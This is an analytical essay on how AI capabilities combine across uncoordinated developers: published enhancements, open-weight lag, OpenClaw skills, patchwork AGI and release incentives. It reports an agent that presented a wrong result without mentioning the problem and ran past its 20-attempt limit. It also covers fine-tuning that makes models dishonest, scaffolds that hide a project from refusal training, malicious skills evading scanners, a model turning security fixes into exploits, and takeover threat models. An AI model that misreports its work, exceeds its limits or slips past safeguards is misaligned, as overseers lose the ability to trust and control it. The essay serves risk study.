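Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The compute needed to run the model varied much more. Many enhancements added none, but picking the best of 100 answers took about 200 times as much compute per answer. That expense is a real obstacle for a product with millions of users, but a small one for somebody who needs a dangerous answer once.

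Davidson and colleagues estimated these figures from other people's published results and didn't have high confidence in any single one. The survey is also out of date, since it covers models from the GPT-3 and early GPT-4 period. Developers have since built reasoning and tool use into their products, so adding the same techniques again would presumably gain much less.

The measure fits the threshold model. If a system would need four times its training compute to reach T, its capability gap is a factor of 4, and any enhancement with a gain above 4 closes it. But the gain has to be in the ability in question. One method for training models to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following but no gain on many other language tests. A gain of 20 in arithmetic may therefore not reduce a gap in persuasion.

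The survey offers only weak evidence on whether enhancements add to each other, replace each other or act as complements. In mathematics, clean data alone gave a gain of more than 67, and clean data combined with majority voting, in which the most common of many answers is chosen, gave a gain of more than 2,000. Both figures are lower bounds, and the survey gives none for voting alone, so the two enhancements might be complements or their gains might simply multiply.

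There is better evidence that algorithms and scale are complementary. A single multiplier hides this, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead uses a function f(C) that can change with the amount of compute. Training with the new method and compute C/f(C) then matches training with the old method and compute C. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls the extreme case a "compute-dependent" advance, which brings little or no benefit in small systems and a large one in big systems. A university group could test such an algorithm on the largest model it can afford, report a disappointing result and publish the code. The effect would appear only when a company with a hundred times the computing power tried it. In terms of the condition above, C(B) really is low, and no test the university could run would reveal how much B adds to A.

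### How fast public releases close gaps

More recent measurements suggest that published methods improve quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that training efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) later estimated a factor of about 6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add another factor of 3 a year, while better algorithms and more computing power for the main training together add more than a factor of 10.

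At that last rate, tenfold a year, a borrowed enhancement with a gain of 5 corresponds to a little over eight months of progress, and one with a gain of 20 to about sixteen. A developer whose system is eight months short of a threshold might therefore cross it on the day someone else publishes a suitable method. The conversion is crude because it treats all abilities as one, but it shows why a safety case based on the pace of a developer's own training could fail suddenly.

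Training models to reason before answering is probably the most consequential method to spread since 2023. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, could not complete four steps of the running-total task when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek's R1, the version trained to reason, could complete more than 100. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025, and by November its Chinese rivals Alibaba and Moonshot had open-weight reasoning models of their own. The firms may have borrowed from one another, but they could also have developed their methods separately or learned from earlier work. The evidence of borrowing is clearer for older methods. Davidson and colleagues describe how several groups improved on step-by-step prompting after its publication, and how one team combined another's majority voting with its own data cleaning.

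The lag between closed and open-weight models measures more directly how long a gap lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had estimated three months the previous October. The difference on its index of overall capability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka's figure of 93 days for one score in December 2026 is in the same range.

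The lag is longer on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This is probably because developers can tune their models to public tests, or because the questions leak into the training data. If so, the private figure better reflects the capabilities an integrator would get.

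Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. Such a short lag matters for a component that is dangerous only with the best closed models. The developer of a closed model can change it, watch how customers use it or withdraw it. Several months later, the same component may work equally well with a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Critch and Krueger warned that without some coordination the world could accumulate "AI pollution" that eventually leads to a disaster, and the open-weight lag gives an idea of how quickly this pollution builds up.

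In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a case that almost meets the formal condition. Developers of the Firefox web browser publish security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks combined fixes meant to protect people with a general-purpose model. This isn't quite uncoordinated AI development, because a security fix is information rather than part of an AI system, and the fixes and the model are complements only to the extent that the model couldn't have found the same flaws unaided. The case does show how a harmless release can become harmful when the circumstances around it change.

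Model outputs can close gaps, just as algorithms and weights can. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless outputs from a safeguarded model can increase the harmful capabilities of a separate open model.

### Whether a combination inherits its parts' safety

So far "safe" has meant unable to do harm. A combination clearly doesn't inherit that inability from its components, since the threshold condition describes how it gets lost. But a component can also be safe because it behaves well. Most large developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and respect their users' intentions. If that training still works after somebody adds a component, the combination may be able to do harm but not do it.

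There is a reasonable case that what a developer trained into a model survives these additions, because prompts, scaffolds and voting schemes leave the model's weights alone. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, the prompting and scaffolding techniques with a cost estimate required no fine-tuning. Better execution might even help, since a system that makes fewer mistakes should also make fewer mistakes about its own rules. Contact with other people's systems does not always make a system less safe, either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that taking part "may not lead to degradation of safety performance", which is encouraging but tentative.

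The first argument against this is that fine-tuning does change the weights. Liu and colleagues, mainly at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that a model could become dishonest across many subjects when only 1–5% of its fine-tuning data was bad. An integrator who downloads a large dataset might easily overlook a flaw of that size. Their agents also kept reusing unsafe tools that they had made or found, and explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. A developer can try to measure such damage by fine-tuning its own model before release, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, but it can't do this for every component that a stranger might add.

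Safeguards can also fail when the weights stay the same. A scaffold like MAKER gives each model call one small step without showing the whole task. This is excellent for preventing errors, but a model trained to refuse harmful projects may not refuse if its prompts don't reveal the project. This is one reason to doubt that safety is a property of components at all. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the history of engineering disasters to argue that only a whole system can be safe, in its context of use and including the organisations and people around it. On that definition, the question of whether a system inherits safety from its parts hardly arises, because the parts had none. The definition seems too strict for AI models, because training does make some behaviour more likely in nearly any setting, but the paper is right that testing a part can't replace testing the whole system.

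Spera's proof can't settle this question because it covers what a combination could do and leaves out whatever might hold it back. In its model, taking an ability away from a safe system never makes it unsafe. That is sensible for abilities, but it doesn't hold for safeguards, because removing a filter or a tendency to refuse requests can easily make a system dangerous.

How much good behaviour carries over probably depends on how the integrator combines the parts. If the system calls a new tool or follows a new procedure, it keeps its earlier training, though that training may not cover the new situation. If the integrator fine-tunes the model, fine-tuning may weaken that training. If the published algorithm is a better way to train models from scratch, the new model won't have the old one's safety training unless somebody repeats it. The example of Groups A and B doesn't specify which method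 the integrator uses, and the risk is quite different in each case.

This weakens the step that Critch and Krueger take from "uncoordinated" to "misaligned". Let h be the chance that one of the components was well aligned and that its good behaviour carries over to the whole. Let m be the chance that a prepotent system without any such inheritance is misaligned. Then:

P(misaligned) = (1 − h) × m

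The human fragility argument implies that m is high. If m is 95%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and nothing carries over, the combined system is 95% likely to be misaligned, as Critch and Krueger's reasoning suggests. With development equally uncoordinated, that likelihood falls to about 48% if h is 50%, and to about 10% if h is 90%.

The evidence on h is mixed, and it comes from systems that are nowhere near prepotent. It would be a mistake to assume that h is high, but there is also little reason to set it at zero for a system whose main component had extensive safety training and whose weights haven't changed. Even a 10% chance of a system that humanity could neither stop nor survive would be intolerable, so the practical case for testing combinations doesn't depend on Critch and Krueger's stronger conclusion.

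## Agents that acquire abilities from other people's releases

In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A's system learns about Group B's algorithm and starts using it on its own. This was the most speculative step in the story in 2020. With most post-training enhancements, by contrast, a person reads about the method and applies it.

Software now does more of this work. A person may install a component for an agent, an agent may find and install one itself, or an agent may read a publication and build the method from its description. The less the person does, the less likely anyone is to think about what the combination could do. All three happened in 2026, although some worked much better than others.

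### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has made it common for people to extend their agents with strangers' work. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, trace the program to November 2025, when Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built a WhatsApp relay as a weekend project. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or xAI, or to one that runs locally. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that it can switch between models according to performance, cost or availability, so an agent can keep working when a company withdraws a model.

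Users extend the program with skills, which are mainly instructions in ordinary language. Anyone can publish a skill on a public registry called ClawHub. The agent starts with only a short description of each installed skill and reads a skill's full instructions when it seems relevant. Weidener and colleagues describe how, within about ten weeks, contributed skills turned the WhatsApp relay into a program that could control a web browser, run commands, operate smart homes, track a user's health and hold spoken conversations.

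A tool is a program with fixed inputs, such as a web search. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill, by contrast, usually describes how to reach a goal, and the model decides which tools to call. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions with a different model or task, which makes it hard to test on its own.

According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a user can install a skill with a short request such as "install skill vetter", which the agent turns into a request to ClawHub. If the agent is unsure which skill the user means, it searches the registry and takes the top result. So even when a person decides to install a skill, the agent may pick which one. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw nevertheless treats every loaded skill as one that its operator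 put there on purpose. It wrote downloaded skills straight into the agent's workspace without checking a signature, and loaded skills ran with the operator's privileges.

### Agents that choose their own skills

Some agents install skills without being asked. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that by March 2026, the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets an agent browse the registry and add skills as it needs them. *SkillNet* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that searches a repository when a user sets it an unfamiliar task, then downloads the matching skills and applies them. It also turns successful results into new skills. The agent therefore plays the roles of both groups in the 2020 example, since it uses strangers' releases and produces material for other agents to use.

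The person can also leave the choice of skills entirely to the agent. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) includes a test request for an agent to find skills on a subject, list the five most downloaded and install the three most relevant. The person making this request knows the subject but hasn't read any of the skills.

Choosing well is much harder than installing. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 real skills from open-source repositories and tested agents on 84 tasks. Other researchers had already written skills tailored to these tasks, some of which came close to spelling out the solution. The team made the conditions gradually more realistic, until the agents had to search the whole collection and the tailored skills were no longer in it. The results for Anthropic's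 Claude Opus 4.6 were:

| How the agent got its skills | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It had to load all the tailored skills | 55.4% |
| It had the tailored skills and chose which to load | 51.2% |
| It had the tailored skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| It searched a collection that included the tailored skills | 40.1% |
| It searched a collection without the tailored skills | 38.4% |
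| It had no skills | 35.4% |

An agent that had to find the tailored skills itself got less than a quarter of the gain they could have provided. Search was only part of the problem, because Claude often didn't read useful skills even when it was given them directly. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the skills they found in the general collection than with none, apparently because they followed unhelpful instructions.

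More skills don't necessarily help, either. *SkillSeek* (2026) cites tests in which one relevant skill raised an agent's results by 17.8%, two or three raised them by 18.6%, and four or more by only 5.9%. An agent that had to read all 192 skills in a modest collection did no better than one with none and cost 59% more to run. Skills can therefore interfere with one another, and a combination may be weaker than its best part, so danger may not grow steadily with the size of a registry.

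Relying on this clumsiness would be rash. When at least some of the skills an agent had found were relevant, Liu and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by letting it try them out and adapt them to the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents for which nobody had written tailored skills, searching for skills and adapting them raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. The stronger model was also better at ignoring irrelevant skills, and developers have released considerably stronger models since those tests.

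### The ClawHub registry

The most detailed study of the registry is *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), which compares copies of ClawHub's listings from 20 March, 22 June and 14 July 2026. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed part of the March copy from later records. The number of skills rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in the 91 days to June. Activity peaked in March, and by May far fewer people were adding skills. Nearly two-thirds of the skills visible in June dated from March and April.

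Downloads were concentrated, though perhaps less than one might expect. The top 1% of skills accounted for 21% of the 62 million downloads, and the top 10% for 47%. The median skill had 515 downloads. Downloads measure attention rather than use, so this doesn't mean that 515 people relied on it. Still, a skill can reach hundreds of machines without becoming well known, and an agent that needs an unusual ability may look for such a skill.

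Few users left any sign that they had examined what they downloaded. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the listings had no stars or comments. Of the skills they could read, 85.06% contained text suggesting at least one of twelve sensitive abilities, such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. Their detector mostly matched patterns in the text, so it could show what a skill mentions but not what an agent would do with it. Many skills are also useful because of their sensitive abilities.

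ClawHub displays results from three automatic security scanners. All three had covered 61,990 skills, and they disagreed about whether to flag 23,702 of them (38%). All three flagged only 446. To check the scanners, two experienced annotators judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed human review, a much lower bar than being malicious, and the worst caught 22%. The annotators also judged that about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed review. These rates come from a pool of only 276 skills whose exact versions the researchers could confirm, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

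Most security research on ClawHub concerns skills that are harmful by design. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) mentions an attack in which someone planted 1,184 of them. These are a different problem from uncoordinated development. A skill that steals passwords fails the safe-parts condition because it needs only an ordinary agent to run it, and such agents already exist. A scanner can in principle detect such a skill by reading it. But a skill that is harmful only alongside another skill, or with a stronger model than its author had, might pass even a perfect scan, because the scanners assess skills one at a time. *VeriGrey* also criticizes the scanners for this.

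### Agents that build published methods

Group B published its algorithm as a paper, with no installable package. To use it, an agent has to find the paper, understand it, write working code and check that the code reproduces the published results.

In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) divided this work between two companies' products. OpenAI's ChatGPT searched for recent papers whose code and data were public and quick to run. Anthropic's Claude Code then read a paper, reproduced its result and tried to beat it in at most 20 attempts. Suwannik did this for eleven algorithms in eleven fields, including network security, molecular simulation and bioinformatics. Claude Code reported improving all eleven, each within a working day. In one case the new program was 193 times faster.

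The eleven successes are somewhat weaker evidence of the agent's ability than the count implies. Suwannik chose papers that suited the method, and one of the eleven came from a student seminar rather than ChatGPT's search. Nobody checked the new code line by line, and the prompt told the agent to stop at the first improvement, however small. Claude Code also sometimes used the wrong data and presented a plausible result without mentioning a problem, so Suwannik had to catch the mistake. A person chose the field, handed over the paper and judged the outcome. But the agent didn't always follow its instructions. In the graph-learning experiment, it had not beaten the published result after 20 attempts, so it continued to 38.

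Agents find it harder to build from a description when they must reproduce a whole paper rather than one number in it. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) asked agents to reproduce research from several disciplines in 93 tasks, each graded on a detailed checklist. In runs of about six hours, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 59% of the available credit, but it scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did almost as well and refused about 12% of the tasks. Average scores ranged from 34% for certain radio components to 84% for computational materials science. Agents were better at modelling and running experiments than at producing results that confirmed the original paper's findings.

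An agent that completely succeeds on only 14% of papers could still have a good chance of closing a capability gap if it has several papers to choose from. Suppose ten published methods would each close the gap, and the agent has an independent 14% chance of getting each to work. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that misunderstands one method may misunderstand similar ones, so the true figure would probably be lower. For some dangerous abilities there may be only one suitable paper, or none.

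The remaining human task is to choose what to read, and research systems have begun to do this as well. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes one that works as follows:

1. A planning agent writes six plans for searching the scientific literature.
2. For each plan, a retrieval agent searches an index of papers and ranks the results by relevance and by how useful they are for generating ideas. Its instructions tell it to ignore the authors' reputations and the number of citations.
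3. The agent downloads papers in ranked order until it has three it can read, and notes the techniques that might transfer to its own problem.
4. A reviewing agent screens the resulting ideas, and the system runs the most feasible ones.

This is very close to what Group A's system does in the 2020 example. The author of a little-known algorithm can't assume that such a system will overlook it, because the system ranks transferable methods above famous ones.

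An agent can now install even the ability to build methods from papers. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) packages this ability as a skill, which gives the agent a permanent workspace and a set of checks that stop it from simply declaring that it has finished. Once a person installs the skill, the agent can use it to acquire many other methods without further installations.

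### How far this is from prepotence

None of these systems is close to prepotent. An OpenClaw agent runs on a computer that its owner can switch off, and it often depends on a company that can cut off its access to a model. The skills people share mostly help with office work, programming and household devices. Nothing in the studies of ClawHub suggests that any combination of skills would let an agent outdo the world's scientists, copy itself faster than people could respond, or persuade governments to give up their resources.

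Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, attracted many registered agents, but they showed very little ability to work together. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within 72 hours it reported 1.5 million registered agents. According to Weidener and colleagues, security researchers then found that only about 17,000 people owned these agents, and one researcher showed that a single agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts. Most comments received no reply. Ruan gives a later figure of over 770,000 registered agents and cites a study in which about 12% of them were active and attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded 6.7% of the time.

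OpenClaw agents routinely meet most of the conditions for uncoordinated development. Separate groups wrote the program, trained the model and wrote the skills. They share a format, but no plan to build any particular combination. Their contributions are usually safe alone, and no group produces the result by itself. The only condition not met is that the combination be dangerous. OpenClaw is therefore good evidence that the process Critch and Krueger described can happen, and happens all the time, but no evidence that it leads to an ability that people can't control.

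### Patchwork AGI

In the 2020 example, one system gains one missing ability. Under a newer hypothesis, a group of agents could reach a dangerous level even if no agent gains a new ability. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may instead first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that hand each task to whichever of them does it best.

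Eric Drexler has been credited with an early version of the idea. In his 2019 *Comprehensive AI Services* model, he argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent.

One example is a financial report. Agent A receives the assignment and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. None of the four agents could produce the analysis alone.

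The example is a little weak because the agents differ mainly in their tools. A single capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code could write the whole report. The example would be more convincing if the agents belonged to different firms, and one had a subscription to a private database while another could see a client's accounts, because a more intelligent agent would still lack that access.

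Differences in skill can matter too. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build an economic model in which a worker's overall competence is the harmonic mean of two skills, a kind of average that gives extra weight to the lower one. A programmer who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of:

2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

A writer with the opposite scores also has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of programmers and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. A team of only programmers stays at 1.8, however large it gets. Copies of one AI model likewise share its weaknesses, so a patchwork gains most from agents that differ from each other. Such agents are more likely to come from different developers.

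Such agents need a way to find and understand one another. Tomašev and colleagues think shared communication standards may matter as much as the agents' skills. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardises how agents access tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025 with more than 50 partners, lets agents discover one another and communicate. Ruan also describes a standard for small payments between agents, with backers including Coinbase, Visa and Google. If connecting agents continues to take a lot of effort, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to remain sparse and any general ability to arrive later. If it comes to take almost no effort, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

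General ability might then appear gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, which would require a better orchestrator, a program that divides up tasks and picks the right agent and tools for each part. The existing agents stay below the threshold T because nothing organises them well, and the orchestrator is harmless without agents to direct. Whoever publishes the orchestrator is in Group B's position. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a patchwork with no central orchestrator, in which agents borrow or buy abilities from one another. Another patchwork they allow for hires human specialists for narrow tasks but sets the goals itself.

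The hypothesis covers networks that nobody set out to build. It excludes a company that deliberately builds AGI out of modules, because that company could add safeguards as it went along. There may be no clear moment when an unplanned network becomes AGI, since every agent in it would still pass its own tests as a narrow system. The proposed sign of AGI is that a group routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Critch's production web is a similar idea on the scale of an economy.

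A patchwork AGI would not necessarily be prepotent. Doing what humans routinely do is a much lower standard than outdoing the best scientists and engineers combined, and people might be able to shut the network down. The network could come closer to being prepotent if it ran very large numbers of agents quickly and other parts of society came to depend on it.

### Objections from single companies and single models

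So far, the most capable systems have not come about this way. Each of the large agent teams of 2026 worked inside a single company. OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, and the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were all OpenAI's. A company that owns every agent can train them together, give them the same goal and let them share their full working state, which rival firms can't do with each other's agents.

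Coordination is difficult even with them. Imas and colleagues report that, in OpenAI researchers' experience, agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour. This is presumably because working alone brings immediate benefits, while specialising helps only if the others specialise too. Noam Brown, one of those researchers, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by leading AI systems to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time.

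Published tests suggest the same thing. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, for reasons such as losing information during handoffs. In another study from that year, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. Without a coordinator, errors also grew by up to 17 times as they passed between agents. Both studies used older models, so failure rates are probably lower today. However, more recent work still found that adding agents brought only about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

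Tomašev and colleagues' case also relied on the limits of single models. They wrote that no model or agent had come close to the full range of human abilities, and that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The three-hour figure is out of date, as the strongest agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim about range is also dated. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on *PAPERBENCHX*, across fields as different as radio engineering and materials science, without help from a team of specialists.

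A specialist model complements a general model only if it can do something the general model can't. As general models improve, fewer specialists meet that condition, which seriously weakens the claim that general ability will appear in a network first. If one company's model reaches the threshold alone, that is not uncoordinated development.

### Better coordination with the same agents

Tomašev and colleagues argue on economic grounds that there would be demand for many different agents, and for programs to direct work among them, however capable the best single model is. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if prices fall, a specialised model may still be slightly cheaper. This argument is plausible for ordinary business software but less persuasive for the most dangerous abilities, because someone seeking those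 might gladly pay for the best model.

Difficulty coordinating is itself a capability gap. If agents are already competent and lack only a good way of working together, a single release could provide one. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) shows mathematically how this could happen without changing any agent.

In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses whether to go ahead or hold back. If both go ahead, they collide and each loses 1 point. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that can't tell who should take which role choose at random and average only 2.5. To do better they need a signal, and each agent's visible record of past behaviour provides one. An agent that has often gone ahead looks like a leader, so others hold back, which strengthens the record.

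Whether these roles last depends on a product of four factors:

loop gain = persistence of records × agents' reasoning capacity × quality of signals and matching × strength of shared conventions

When the loop gain is below 1, roles fade before they can reinforce themselves. When it is above 1, they persist without outside help, and the group earns rewards that it could not earn before. The platform can double the third factor by pairing likely leaders with likely followers instead of pairing agents at random. This would raise a population's loop gain from 0.6 to 1.2 without making any agent more capable, so tests of individual agents would not detect the change.

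In the same model, if the agents' reasoning capacity is below a certain floor, an orchestrator can't keep the roles going even with the best possible pairing. The low success rate of Moltbook's crowd in early 2026 could be due to either reasoning capacity below a floor of this kind or a lack of good coordination.

The result rests on theory and simulations, and no one has yet tested it on real language-model agents. The model's agents play a simple game, and stable roles are a long way from general intelligence. Puelma Touzel interprets the coordinated state as equivalent to a patchwork AGI, but the mathematics doesn't prove this. The model establishes that a fixed population can change abruptly when its environment improves. OpenAI's agents showed some sign of the necessary behaviour in practice when they set up their own message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

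Imas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from economics. In their example, a firm's productivity per worker peaks at a size that depends on how well its members coordinate, which they express as a number y:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

At y = 0.75, their figure for human specialists, the best team size is 6. It rises to 16.5 at y = 0.9 and to 174 at y = 0.99. Above y = 1, there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. A small improvement near that point can therefore turn an economy of small teams into one where the largest firm always wins, even if the workers get no better at their own tasks. The authors admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc and present their scenarios as consequences of the assumptions, not as forecasts.

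Their result supports the patchwork hypothesis's idea of a sudden change, but not its idea that many developers would share in it, because the winner is one giant firm running copies of the same AI. Puelma Touzel's model also has one party clearly in charge. The company that runs the platform controls every factor except the agents' reasoning capacity, and it holds the records that someone could use to predict the change.

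The patchwork hypothesis is strongest where no company can monitor the combined system or shut it down. OpenClaw is a modest example, because it made existing models more useful without altering them and keeps each user's data on that user's computer, with no central server. If an equally open program someday coordinated agents from many firms well enough to cross a dangerous threshold, its author might have no records of what the agents did and no way to turn the program off.

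## Why each developer may release anyway

Some members of both groups in the 2020 example might foresee the danger and still not prevent it. Critch and Krueger explain that "perhaps the local incentives of each group were to continue working" on their products. They compare the groups to countries that keep producing carbon emissions.

This explanation could cover two different failures. In an incentive failure, a group knows what the combination would do but releases its part anyway, because most of the harm falls on other people. In a knowledge failure, the group doesn't know, or greatly underestimates how likely the danger is. A fine might deter a group that doesn't care enough about the harm, but it would do little to deter one that believes its release is harmless.

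### A game with two releases

Suppose Groups A and B each gain 3 by releasing their component. If both release, the combination causes a loss of 10, which falls equally on ten parties, the two groups among them. The groups' own results, with A's first, are:

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each group does better by releasing, whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 0 if the other group holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other group releases. Yet when both release, the total for all ten parties is 3 + 3 − 10 = −4, compared with 0 if both hold back.

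Both groups finish with 2, which they prefer to 0, while the eight bystanders are left worse off. This differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Critch and Krueger's statement that the groups "failed to coordinate" is therefore a little misleading, because A and B would have agreed to release even if they had met beforehand and discussed everything openly. The result would change only if someone represented the bystanders or made each group bear a loss of more than 3.

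Rivalry can turn the game into a real Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a group that holds back while its rival releases loses 2 in market share, and each group's share of the damage is 4 instead of 1. A group whose rival releases still does better by releasing too, since −1 is better than −2. But both groups would now prefer to hold back together and get 0, so an agreement between them would help. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on safety dilemmas framed as standard games, also treats capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

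### When the releasers would die too

The incentives change if the combined system would destroy the releasers, as a misaligned prepotent AI would. Suppose each of the ten parties would lose 1,000. If Group B knows that A has released and that its own release would complete the system, it compares a gain of 3 with a result of −997 and holds back out of self-interest alone. The game now resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each group wants to release unless the other already has.

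For the accident to happen, then, the group whose release is decisive must either be ignorant of the danger or think it unlikely. If p is its estimate of the chance of disaster, a self-interested group releases when:

3 > 1,000 × p, or p < 0.3%

If the group estimates the chance at 0.1%, it expects to gain 3 − 1 = 2, so it releases. But if the true chance is 5%, the expected result is 3 − 50 = −47. This is a knowledge failure, because the group would have held back had it known the true chance.

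But the estimate of 0.1% might be correct. In that case the group gains 2 on average, while the ten parties together lose 7, because their combined expected loss is 10. The release is worthwhile for the ten parties as a whole only below 0.03%. So releasers can still have an incentive to make a release that is bad for everyone combined, even when their own lives are at stake, though only at low probabilities. With billions of people instead of ten parties, the gap would be far wider, although most researchers presumably care about more lives than their own.

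Incentives can also explain why a group doesn't find out whether a combination is dangerous. If the group estimates the risk at 0.1%, a perfect test would save it an expected loss of about 1, so it won't pay more than 1 for the test. The same test would save all ten parties a total of about 10. If the test costs 4, the group has no selfish reason to run it, even though the parties together would save more than it costs.

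Real developers sometimes misjudge their own systems. Z.ai wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", even though the company had kept the previous version's base model and changed only the post-training. If a company can be surprised by further training of its own model, Group B can hardly be expected to predict how its algorithm will affect a system it has never seen.

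Ignorance also makes it harder for groups to coordinate. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges considers developers whose AI systems might conflict. Developers who don't know of this risk might still solve the problem by trial and error, adjusting each release until the systems no longer conflict, but Torges regards this as less likely than deliberate coordination. Trial and error also requires failures mild enough for the developers to survive and try again.

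### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release doesn't require selfishness at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good and can each take some action alone. If they judge its value independently, the most optimistic judgement decides what happens, and the more people there are, the further above the truth that judgement is likely to be. If each of N people has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

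1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose any of five groups could supply the missing part of a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its release safe. The chance that at least one group releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Five is a realistic number because the timeline of important open-weight models in Lambert's lecture includes releases from six developers since the start of 2025.

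Needing two parts gives some protection, but less when several groups could supply each one. If each part had only one possible supplier, and each supplier had a 10% chance of releasing its part in error, both parts would be released 1% of the time. With five possible suppliers for each part, that rises to about 17%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that one person misjudges the action, from the size of the harm. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person misjudges it about 16% of the time, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50% for four people and 58% for five. Terrible actions are less likely to be taken, because fewer people mistake them for good ones. This is less reassuring for components, since developers may be unable to tell from a harmless-looking algorithm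 how terrible the combination would be.

The 41% chance of a release assumes that the five groups make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same published tests and always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10%. AI developers share many tests and assumptions, so the true figure for a case like this is probably between the two.

The curse can also operate within a group. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' hypothetical cases, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Similarly, if any member of Group A or B can post the code, it may not help much that "some members" see the danger.

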